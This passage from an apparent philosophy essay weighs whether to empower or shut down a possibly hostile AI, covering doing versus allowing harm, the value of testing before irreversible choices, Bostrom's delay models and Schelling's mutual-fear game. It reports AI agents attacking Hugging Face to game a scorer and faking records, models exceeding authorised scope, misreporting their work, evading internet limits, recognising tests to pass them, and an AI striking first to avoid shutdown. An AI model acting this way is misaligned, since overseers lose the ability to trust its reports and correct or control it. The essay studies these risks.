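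Lazar's theory, unlike ordinary decision theory, does not always require the best option. He thinks a person may divert a runaway trolley from ten people onto two, and may save her own son instead of the ten, but may not save her son by diverting a trolley onto two others. These judgements are inconsistent if all reasons are weighed on a single scale, but they make sense if some reasons can justify an act without making it a duty. Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, likewise argue that causing a lesser evil is often permissible without being required.

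Sven Ove Hansson and Sergio Tenenbaum doubt that any method of this kind can work. One difficulty is that recklessness seems to wrong people even when nobody gets hurt. If the seven handed over power without checking anything and the AI turned out to be benign, people could still complain about the gamble. Lazar can account for some of this, since he thinks killing an innocent person is worse when the killer thought the victim was more likely to be innocent. But a table of deaths leaves out any wrong in the gamble itself.

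In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker claims that a deontologist could hardly oppose advanced AI without hypocrisy, because she too endangers others when she drives to work. He adds that anyone who argues about the size of the risks has accepted consequentialism. He is right that risking deaths cannot always be wrong. But a deontologist can weigh probabilities and still count the deaths she causes more heavily than those she allows, a distinction consequentialists reject. She can therefore drive to work and still oppose the AI, because the AI poses a far greater risk.

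### The weighted calculation

Suppose the group counts each death it causes as ten deaths it allows. In the epidemic case, refusing allows 20 million deaths. If the group hands over full power and the AI is benign, the million people who die are victims of the epidemic, so the group has only allowed their deaths. If the AI is hostile, the group treats the 1,000 million deaths as caused, and they count as 10,000 million. The break-even probability is

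(20 − 1) / (10,000 − 1) ≈ 0.19 per cent.

In the shut-down case, switching the AI off causes 20 million deaths, which count as 200 million. Leaving it on allows either 1 million or 1,000 million. The break-even probability is

(200 − 1) / (1,000 − 1) ≈ 19.9 per cent.

The table shows how the thresholds change with the weight.

| Weight of a death caused | Epidemic case: refuse above | Shut-down case: switch off above |
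|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.19% | 19.9% |
| 50 | 0.038% | 100% |

If the group gave each death it caused more than 50 times the weight of each death it allowed, it would leave the AI on even if it knew the AI was hostile, and let 1,000 million people die to avoid killing 20 million. The thousand-to-one weight may sound reasonable for a single killing, but it is therefore hard to defend here.

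The weight also affects limited use. If a hostile AI with limited access would itself kill the 30 million, a weight of ten lowers the chance of hostility that justifies refusing from 54.5 to about 4.1 per cent. Advisers who put that chance between 5 and 40 per cent would all recommend limited use if all deaths counted equally, but with this weight they should all recommend refusal.

### When a hostile AI does the killing

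The threshold of 0.19 per cent applies only if the group counts as causing the deaths when a hostile AI kills people. The seven might object that the AI would be the killer and that they had only given it the opportunity. On Foot's account, someone who removes an obstacle to a harmful sequence allows the harm. If giving the AI access to the laboratories only removes an obstacle, the extra weight on causing harm no longer applies and the threshold returns to 1.9 per cent.

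One of Quinn's examples suggests otherwise. A passenger is travelling by train to rescue some drowning people when she sees someone tied to the track ahead. She could stop the train but lets it run because she wants to reach her destination. Quinn thinks she kills the person on the track, because the train is acting as her agent. The group would be using the AI in much the same way if the AI, while carrying out the group's task, killed the inhabitants of an infected city by sealing it off and leaving them to starve. An AI that killed for its own purposes fits the example less well, because it would no longer be pursuing the group's goal.

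Whether the group causes harm or merely allows it may also depend on whether the AI is an agent. If the AI is only an elaborate tool, no other agent comes between the group's decision and the deaths, and the group has caused those deaths. Anyone who doubts that machines can be responsible for what they do should therefore hold the group more responsible. Woollard argued in 2023 that how the distinction between causing and allowing harm applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not yet exist.

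Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat removing a barrier to harm as a separate category. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid it than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. If the group gave such deaths a weight of three, it would refuse full power at a risk above about 0.63 per cent and would prefer refusal to limited use above about 14.6 per cent. This middle weight seems more reasonable than either extreme for an AI that turns on people for its own reasons, because the seven would have knowingly created the danger but would not have chosen the killing.

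The seven might also say that some other group will empower the AI if they don't. Frances Howard-Snyder's example of a torturer counters this argument. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a man to death. If he had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz has still killed the man, and the fact that Hans would have done it doesn't excuse him. If another group would hand over power anyway, refusing saves fewer lives from the AI, and the seven should change their estimate of the death toll, but they would still be responsible for what they did themselves.

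### Favouring the status quo

If harm caused counts ten times as much as harm allowed, a group that puts the chance of hostility between 0.19 and 19.9 per cent should neither give the AI power nor take it away. The doctrine thus favours the existing arrangement. At a 5 per cent chance of hostility, switching the AI off kills 20 million people, while leaving it on has an expected toll of about 51 million. Few people would call it cautious to leave the AI on and accept 31 million more expected deaths.

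A supporter of the doctrine can answer that it is meant to distinguish between cases with equal death tolls. A surgeon who won't kill one patient to save five others with his organs is respecting that patient's rights, not clinging to the status quo. Each of the 20 million people who depend on the AI has a similar claim not to be killed for the sake of others. This is a good answer, but it assumes that the group would be killing those people and that the group has no responsibility for the AI's position.

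Switching the AI off removes a barrier that holds back the epidemic. Quinn would count this as causing the deaths, while Samuel Rickless, who follows Foot, would count it as allowing them. Jeff McMahan holds that removing a barrier merely allows harm if the person removing it also provided it, and if it either needs that person's continuing support or has not yet begun to work. A doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others seems to allow a death in this way. Since the AI has already begun to work, switching it off allows the deaths if the seven supplied it and their engineers must keep it running, and the threshold then returns to 1.9 per cent. If someone else supplied it, or it runs without their engineers, the seven would be killing.

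Most of the preference for the status quo disappears if the group created it. Suppose the seven gave the AI its power last year. They are then in a position like that of a woman in Nathan Hanna's example, who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person who will drink from it. Hanna thinks she must give the warning even if she could save five other people from drowning instead, so staying silent is worse than merely allowing a death. But she may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink, so staying silent is less bad than killing. If deaths from an AI that the seven installed had a middle weight of three, and deaths from switching it off kept a weight of ten, the threshold would be 199/2,999, or about 6.6 per cent. If both had a weight of ten, it would be about 2 per cent.

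Some psychologists suspect that the distinction between causing and allowing harm is partly an effect of wording. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When one plan would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same plan was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it. People may likewise see the shut-down case as killing 20 million or as ending a rescue, depending on which situation they regard as normal. Kamm replies that the right baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing, and that the driver may not kill the man in the road even though everyone involved stands to lose a life. Her reply protects the doctrine in ordinary cases, but the shut-down case is both unusual and underdescribed. According to the Stanford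 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colombo argues that the distinction is less reliable in cases of either kind.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise the broader problem that almost anything people do will have distant effects that kill someone, so a person who counts the deaths she causes more heavily should apparently do as little as possible. As Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) explain in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Mogensen and MacAskill argue that unforeseen benefits would not balance the unforeseen harms, because doing good has no special moral importance to match that of doing harm. If causing a death counts ten times as much as preventing one, an act equally likely to do either would look clearly wrong.

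One response is to ask whether an act raises anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. In the shut-down case, suppose nobody can tell who would die. Each of 8,000 million people then has a 0.25 per cent chance of dying if the group switches the AI off and, at a 5 per cent chance of hostility, about a 0.64 per cent chance if it stays on. Switching it off makes everyone safer, so it is unclear whom the extra weight protects. This is the best reason not to rely on the 19.9 per cent threshold. It doesn't refute the doctrine, though, because the people who would die may be easy to identify. For example, hospital patients who need a drug that only the AI's laboratories make would go from a small risk of death to almost certain death if the group switched the AI off.

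### Certain, identified and possible victims

*Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) collects research on how differently people treat identified and unidentified victims. People are more inclined to help those already identified as being in great danger than unidentified people who will suffer just as much. The book opens with the 2010 cave-in that trapped 33 Chilean miners. Cohen and colleagues report that the rescue cost an estimated $10 million to $20 million, or roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per miner, although nobody had paid for safety measures that would have been more cost-effective.

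The seven may be certain that the epidemic will kill 20 million people without knowing who those people are. As it spreads, more of the victims will become identified patients, while the people a hostile AI might kill remain hypothetical. Sympathy for the patients will then push the group towards accepting the AI's help, although no figure in the table has changed. In the shut-down case, sympathy for the patients who depend on the AI will push the group towards leaving it on. Sympathy for identified victims therefore favours the AI in both cases, whereas the doctrine of doing and allowing favours it only when it already has power.

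Contractualism gives one argument that this pull is a moral reason. Contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and they compare individuals' complaints without adding them up. Suppose the epidemic will kill all 20 million people on an island and nobody else. Each islander is certain to die if the group refuses, while everyone else faces about a 0.6 per cent risk of death if it hands over full power to an AI with a 5 per cent chance of being hostile. An "ex ante" contractualist, who compares people's prospects before the outcome is known, would side with the islanders, even though handing over power has an expected toll of 51 million deaths.

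An "ex post" contractualist looks at how people actually fare. If the AI is hostile, a billion people will have complaints as strong as any islander's. This view is more convincing here because the tiny risk to each person, which may seem trivial to them, comes from a single event that would kill an eighth of humanity.

*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post about a paper by Kowalczyk, describes a case that makes identification look more like a bias. Three people are inside suitcases, one on top of a track and two at the bottom, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the top suitcase off kills the person in it and saves the other two, so it cuts each person's risk of death from two thirds to one third. All three would want someone to push. If someone first opened the suitcases, the person on top would object, and it would seem wrong to kill her. Yet everyone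 knew from the start that somebody was on top and would object if identified. A person who would push only while the suitcases are closed has a reason to avoid finding out who is inside, which is a strange thing for morality to encourage.

Deaths that are certain may also deserve extra weight, whether or not anyone can identify the victims. Lazar imagines a soldier who knows that his friends will be in danger if he stays at home but cannot put a probability on whether the war is unjust. Many people would tell him to give somewhat more weight to what he knows clearly. If the seven followed this advice, they would give extra weight to the 20 million deaths, which favours accepting the AI's help. Under maxmin expected utility, the same ambiguity is a reason to avoid the AI. Both responses reflect a dislike of acting on vague odds, so that dislike alone does not settle what the group should do.

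*Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* considers how policy should handle disagreement about these claims. The seven could allow for it by giving identified victims a modest extra weight. If they can identify everyone the epidemic would kill and they count each of those deaths twice, the break-even probability for full power rises from 1.9 to about 3.8 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance of hostility, refusing would therefore still have the lower weighted toll.

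## Evidence about an AI's intentions and the value of waiting

Nearly every calculation for the epidemic case depends on *p*, the chance that the AI is hostile. If the seven people could learn more about the AI, they might not need to settle which decision rule is right or how much extra weight to give a death they cause. But the epidemic kills people while they investigate. They also have to decide what evidence to look for, which is harder with an AI than it sounds.

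### What it means for an AI to intend something

When people say that an AI intends something, they may mean the goal it states. The AI in the epidemic case would presumably say that it wants to save lives, but this is almost worthless as evidence because a hostile AI would give the same answer as a benign one. Even an AI with no tendency to deceive could describe itself wrongly, because the process that produces its answers about its goals may differ from the one that produces the rest of its behaviour.

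An AI's intentions may also mean a goal that people infer from its conduct. If a dog tries the door, then the window and then a gap in the fence, it probably wants to get out. But several goals can fit the same conduct. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* describes a case from October 2026, in which OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol did not send an internal alert about possibly misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had told it to review a chat channel without sending messages, and the model reasoned that an alert would break that instruction. It could have been too obedient, or it could tend to avoid oversight and have used the instruction as an excuse. One incident can't show which it was, so OpenAI is checking for such a tendency.

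Finally, they may mean a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, an AI could be disposed to cooperate while people can switch it off and to disobey once they can't. The seven most need to know about the AI's dispositions, since they are asking what it would do with full power. Dispositions are also the hardest to establish, because nobody has seen the AI with full power.

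Tests of GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, show how much an AI's behaviour can depend on the circumstances. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's own evaluations found that the model was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. The UK's AI Security Institute found roughly the opposite in simulated cybersecurity scenarios run without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of the institute's runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds but went ahead because it thought the action was harmless, or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The two sets of results could both be accurate, in which case any claim about whether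 Astra stays within its limits needs to specify the situations it covers.

An AI might also have no stable intention. Its goals could change from day to day, depending on how people word a request or which other AIs it meets. No investigation could then reveal whether it was benign or hostile, because it would be neither. Suppose that an AI with full power has a 0.1 per cent chance each month of turning on people. On the day it takes over, it has no plan to harm anyone and could honestly pass any test of its aims. Yet the chance that it will turn on people within eight months is about 0.8 per cent, already above the 0.72 per cent at which limited use becomes better than full power. Within ten years the chance is about 11 per cent. Giving the AI power for a shorter time would reduce this danger, but testing it more thoroughly at the start would not.

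### What drove the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. About 1,200 of them made contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident left an unusually large record of AI systems reasoning about what to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined that record with a researcher from Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

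The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Unintended flaws had made many of their tasks impossible, and they wanted a passing score anyway. METR found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the shared effort, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Whenever the investigators saw agents reason about faking the record of their actions, the aim was to fool the scorer, not people.

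The agents were pursuing a good score and accepted the harm to Hugging Face as a means to it. They were neither trying to hurt anybody nor doing what OpenAI hoped, so their motives fit neither column of the epidemic table. An AI with similar motives, told to reduce recorded deaths in the epidemic, might falsify the records or lock sick people out of the hospitals that record deaths. A test for ill will would miss this AI, which has none. The seven would need a third column for it and a different kind of test. The agents also readily helped one another, which is a warning to anyone who plans to have one AI monitor another.

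These findings should be treated with care for several reasons. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. The evidence about motives also comes largely from the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour. But those agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while they looked for ways to disguise their actions, which is some reason to think they weren't writing it for an audience.

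The agents also behaved differently from one another. Over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been in contact for some time before the attack soon joined it, but at least one refused. That agent called another agent's actions malicious, in a passage quoted in the discussion of the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. Someone who had tested only this agent would have formed a very different view of the rest.

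The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behaviour. METR thinks a full inquiry should cover both. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges such an inquiry could take weeks or months. The seven would be asking much the same questions about their AI while people died every day.

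### Why passing a test may prove little

Suppose the seven initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI is hostile. They test it by giving it opportunities to misbehave that are meant to look real. A benign AI passes 95 per cent of the time and otherwise fails by mistake. A hostile AI often guesses that it is being tested and behaves well, so it passes 60 per cent of the time.

Of 1,000 AIs like this one, 900 would be benign and 100 hostile. Of the benign ones, 855 would pass the test and 45 would fail. Of the hostile ones, 60 would pass and 40 would fail. The chance that an AI is hostile is therefore 60/915, or 6.6 per cent, if it passes, and 40/85, or 47 per cent, if it fails. Limited use has the fewest expected deaths whenever the chance of hostility is between 0.72 and 54.5 per cent. Both figures are in that range, so the group should choose limited use whether the AI passes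 or fails, and should not wait even an hour for the test.

Now suppose that a hostile AI passes only 5 per cent of the time. The table compares the two tests.

| | Hostile AI passes 60% | Hostile AI passes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hostility after a pass | 6.6% | 0.58% |
| Chance of hostility after a failure | 47% | 68% |
| Best option after a pass | Limited use | Full power |
| Best option after a failure | Limited use | Refuse |
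| Expected deaths (millions) | 10.2 | 8.7 |

With the better test, the AI has an 86 per cent chance of passing. The group then hands over full power, with an expected toll of 6.8 million. If the AI fails, the group refuses and 20 million people die. The expected toll is

0.86 × 6.8 + 0.14 × 20 ≈ 8.7 million,

compared with 10.2 million for limited use without a test. About 5 million of those 8.7 million expected deaths come from the five AIs in 1,000 that are hostile and pass.

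If a benign AI still passes 95 per cent of the time, the test begins to affect the decision once a hostile AI passes less than 46 per cent of the time, because a failure then leads the group to refuse. A pass justifies full power only if a hostile AI passes less than about 6 per cent of the time. How often a hostile AI passes is therefore the most important fact about the test, and the one the group is least likely to know. To measure it, they would need AIs they knew to be hostile. They could build some, but those might be worse at hiding their hostility than an AI that became hostile unintentionally.

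A test is much weaker if the AI can tell that people are testing it. The trade site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples when it reasoned at length. This awareness doesn't show that the model is hostile, and the figure comes from tests quite unlike the seven's. But suppose a hostile AI noticed their better test 41.1 per cent of the time and always passed when it did. Its overall pass rate would rise from 5 to about 44 per cent. A failure would still be just enough to persuade the group to refuse, but the test would save only about 20,000 lives on average, down from about 1.5 million.

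The group could also repeat the weaker test. If the results were independent, six passes in a row would lower the chance of hostility to 0.70 per cent, just low enough to justify full power. But a hostile AI that can hide once can probably hide again. Suppose 60 per cent of hostile AIs always pass and the rest always fail. After six passes, the chance of hostility is about 8.3 per cent, higher than the 6.6 per cent after one pass. The first pass rules out the hostile AIs that always fail, and those that remain are more likely than an honest AI to keep passing.

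Reading an AI's reasoning might reveal an intention that its conduct conceals, but eWeek describes a trend in which a model can score better on alignment tests while its written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring it. Forkast says that people could monitor GPT-6 Astra more easily than its predecessor from its actions alone. That may help catch misconduct as it happens, but it helps less with a hostile AI that behaves well while it waits for full power. A LessWrong post titled *GPT-6 Astra* rejects any general claim about a model's alignment that rests on how often it misbehaves in simulations of mundane tasks. This seems right for claims about what the model would do with great power, though such tests are still good evidence about mundane tasks.

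### How many days a test is worth

If the epidemic kills 100,000 people a day, and each day of delay adds that many deaths whatever the outcome, the better test justifies a wait of about 15 days. The test saves about 1.5 million lives on average, and a longer wait would cause more deaths than that. This limit is slightly too strict, because if the group ends up refusing, the people who die during the wait would have died anyway. If delay adds deaths only when the AI passes, the limit is about 18 days.

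A perfect test would justify a longer wait, but not an unlimited one. The group would give full power to a benign AI and refuse a hostile one, for an expected toll of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 million deaths. This is 7.3 million below the toll of limited use, so even certainty about the AI is worth waiting at most 73 days for. An inquiry that took months could easily lead to more deaths than it prevented. The group could wait longer if it made the wait less deadly. If a quarantine halved the daily deaths and changed nothing else, the better test would be worth waiting about a month for.

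### Choices that cannot be undone

Waiting has more value when one of the options is irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why in their 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the example of whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who waits can still develop the land next year, but can't restore it after developing it and learning that it was more valuable wild. Developing now therefore gives up the chance to act on what one later learns. Economists call the value of keeping that chance option value. It does not depend on disliking risk, so a group that only wants to minimise expected deaths should count it too.

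Handing over full power resembles developing the land, because a hostile AI would not give the power back. Suppose the chance of hostility is only 0.5 per cent. If the group must choose at once, full power is the best option, with about 6.0 million expected deaths. If it can run the better test first, it can hand over full power after a pass and choose limited use after a failure, which reduces expected deaths to about 1.7 million. The test therefore saves about 4.3 million expected lives and is worth a wait of about 43 days, nearly three times as long as when the chance of hostility was 10 per cent. The test is worth more here, even though the AI is less likely to be hostile, because without it the group would take the irreversible step immediately.

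Waiting can close off options. The 100,000 people who die each day cannot be brought back, and an AI that could stop the epidemic this month might not be able to next month. In the shut-down case, a group that leaves the AI on during its investigation can still switch it off later, but only if the AI does not prevent this. If the AI is preparing to prevent a shutdown, the group might get conclusive evidence just after losing the power to act on it.

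### Bostrom's models of delay

In Bostrom's go/no-go model, with its 97 per cent limit, people could only launch superintelligence now or never. His next model lets them wait while researchers make it safer. The yearly chance of dying is still *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls by the same fraction *g* every year, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). A person's expected remaining years are then

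*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term counts the years lived while waiting, and the second counts the years after the launch for people who survive both the wait and the launch. The total is greatest at

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The table applies these formulas to an initial risk of 50 per cent.

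| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The best wait is longest when progress is moderate. With very slow progress, a year of work cuts the risk only from 50 to 49.5 per cent, while about 2.5 per cent of people die of other causes. Waiting that year therefore lowers the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50 to about 49 per cent. With very fast progress, a year or two removes nearly all the risk, so waiting longer gains little. If the initial risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice is never to launch.

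The most informative column is the risk at launch, which equals (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*) unless it is best to launch at once. This doesn't depend on the initial risk. If researchers cut the risk by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until it falls to about 19 per cent, whether it began at 50 or 95. That is much lower than the 97 per cent limit but still an enormous risk of killing everyone, and the figure depends on Bostrom's decision to count only people who already exist.

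Caring less about later years usually lengthens the wait. A discount of 3 per cent a year raises it from 9.4 to about 11.3 years in the 10 per cent row, because the distant years that a launch would bring count for less. But if life after a launch would be much better than life now, impatient people want to reach it sooner, and discounting can shorten the wait instead. A large enough medical advance also lowers the risk of dying during the wait. In Bostrom's example, age-related decline slows by 90 per cent within five years. Fifty years of safety research would then carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now.

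The steady rate of progress is the least realistic assumption, and Bostrom drops it in a later model. He divides the delay into the time before anyone can build the AI and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the real system. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years and then very little progress. On these assumptions, the best pause often lasts a few months or a few years. In many of his scenarios it is also best to speed up the earlier period to reach the productive stage sooner, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

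That advice is risky for developers who hurry to build the AI and then find that they cannot pause, because they have given up the slower progress of the first period without getting the faster progress of the second. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of their rivals, so one that paused alone could soon be overtaken. The seven already have a working AI, so they can make more use of his prediction that the first weeks of study will teach them the most. If he is right, a short investigation might be worth the delay even though a long one would not.

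### Tests instead of a launch date

In the models so far, people learn nothing unexpected while they wait. In a further model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how risky the AI is. When it first becomes available, the chance that launching it would be catastrophic could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and people consider each figure equally likely. Research then reduces the risk, quickly at first and later slowly. Each time the risk falls by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the AI fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

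The seven starting figures average 50 per cent. Passing such a test at the outset would lower the average to about 20 per cent, and failing would raise it to about 80 per cent. A single test is therefore good at picking out very risky systems but poor at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk, since systems with those risks pass 90 and 80 per cent of the time.

Bostrom computes the best policy, a rule for whether to launch or keep working after each possible series of test results. In most cases the expected delay is short but greater than zero. Unless the AI started out very risky, the policy typically leads to a launch within a year or two. Testing sometimes makes the launch earlier and sometimes makes it safer. Either way it raises expected utility, though only by a small percentage. He attributes the small gain partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not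 very sensitive.

The policy does better than a fixed date because a date has to suit the average system, so it comes too late for an AI that was safe from the start and too early for one that is still dangerous. A policy can use the tests to tell the two apart. People could also choose a policy that ignores the tests, so the best policy cannot do worse than the best date. This argument assumes that people use a single set of probabilities. Under maxmin expected utility, a free test could leave the seven worse off by their own standards. The argument also assumes that whoever runs the tests will act on the results, which Bostrom calls crucial.

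A bigger problem for the seven is that Bostrom's model assumes an AI fails tests as often as it is likely to cause a catastrophe, so one with a 99 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails 99 per cent of its tests. That may be realistic for an AI that is dangerous because it is badly built, but a hostile AI that recognises tests could pass nearly all of them. If safe and dangerous systems passed equally often, the results would not help tell them apart, and the best policy would again be just to set a date. The model therefore supports testing for defects and accidental harm more strongly than testing for concealed hostility.

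A policy of waiting also needs a way to end. Bostrom compares people who keep postponing a launch to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but thinks "not today" each time, and could go on doing so indefinitely. The seven could guard against this by deciding in advance which results would be good enough and what they will do if they have no clear answer after, say, 15 days.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

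OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because of its test results. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more of what OpenAI described as deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The evidence overrode a planned date, much as in Bostrom's testing model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar arrangement for the earlier model, in which an alignment evaluation could block its use even within the company.

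The results don't show that GPT-6.1 Astra was hostile. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. One plausible explanation is that OpenAI trained the model to overcome obstacles and it came to treat the need for permission as another obstacle. That resembles the Hugging Face agents' pursuit of a score. It would explain the overstepping better than it would explain the inaccurate reports, although a model that wants credit for finished work also has a motive to exaggerate. OpenAI said it would look for the root cause.

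The decision came soon after a separate incident. On 20 September, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that, according to OpenAI, this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the incident is not direct evidence about Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and barring internet access. Those measures reduce the harm a model can do, but they give no evidence about what it would do without them. In the epidemic case, they would lower the 1,000 million deaths from a hostile AI without changing the chance that it is hostile.

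Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI had said it would keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to encourage the right behaviour. Such training may correct the fault, but it may also teach a model to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests. If training on the seven's better test raised a hostile AI's pass rate from 5 to 60 per cent, the chance that an AI that passed was hostile would rise from 0.58 to 6.6 per cent. Testers can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of the training, though an AI that has learned to recognise tests in general might pass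 those as well.

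## When each side fears the other

The seven people in the epidemic case have to guess what the AI will do, and an AI with aims of its own would have to guess what they will do, especially whether they mean to switch it off. It might then attack people it would rather have left alone, because it expected them to act against it first. An estimate of how likely a shutdown is and a reason to avoid one would be enough to lead to this, even if the AI didn't feel fear as a person does.

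### The burglar downstairs

In a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* that he first wrote in 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

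A hypothetical game shows when this happens. Two sides each choose whether to wait or strike, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the loss to one side, and the game is the same for both.

| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 |
| Strike | 2 | 6 |

Both sides do best if both wait. Let *q* be the chance that the other side strikes. A side that waits then loses 10*q* on average, and a side that strikes loses 2(1 − *q*) + 6*q*, or 2 + 4*q*. Striking leads to a smaller average loss once *q* is above one third. At 40 per cent, for example, the average loss is 4 from waiting and 3.6 from striking. If each side believes there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will strike, both strike, and each loses 6 and sees its fears confirmed, although neither wanted a fight.

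The threshold depends on how much each of two mistakes lowers a side's payoff. Striking when the other side would have waited lowers it by 2, and waiting when the other side strikes lowers it by 4. Under Schelling's general formula, a side should wait as long as the odds of an attack are below the ratio of these losses. Here the ratio is 2 to 4, which corresponds to a probability of one third.

### Whether fear feeds on itself

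Schelling found that when two careful calculators both know how likely each is to attack irrationally or by accident, the chance of an attack either stays where it began or jumps to certainty. It does not grow gradually as each side worries about the other's worries. If that initial chance is 20 per cent for each side in the game, both choose to wait and the risk rises no further. If it is 40 per cent for one side, the other strikes, and the first side, foreseeing this, strikes too. According to a note in *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995), the political scientist Robert Powell later denied that rational adversaries could get into a spiral of such worries at all.

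Fear can grow gradually if each side responds to danger as nervous people do, by becoming more likely to strike. Suppose each side starts with a 10 per cent chance of striking and adds half of whatever chance it sees in the other. Both chances settle at 20 per cent. If each adds four fifths instead, they settle at 50 per cent. Schelling notes that a committee can behave like this even if every member is calm. Its members have different thresholds, so a few more vote to attack each time the danger appears to rise. He found a similar effect with warning systems, because a system that misses fewer real attacks usually gives more false alarms. If the seven made their monitoring of the AI more sensitive, they would be more likely to shut down a harmless AI by mistake, which would give it more reason to worry about them.

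Even sides that calculate perfectly can fall into a spiral if they don't know enough about each other. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, call this the Hobbesian trap. Suppose neither side in the game knows how much the other would lose by striking alone. The loss could be anything from 0 to 4, with an average of 2 as before, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the other side will strike whatever happens. A side that would lose very little by striking alone then strikes to be safe, which raises the chance of attack to 10 per cent. Sides that would lose slightly more now have a reason to strike too, so the chance rises to about 16 per cent, then to 22.5, 33 and 51, until everyone strikes. If the loss could only be between 1 and 3, which has the same average, nobody would strike out of fear and the chance would stay at 5 per cent.

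The seven would struggle to estimate how much the AI would lose by attacking, so the wider range is probably closer to their position. Evidence that the AI had a lot to lose from a fight would reassure them, even if they learned nothing new about whether it liked people.

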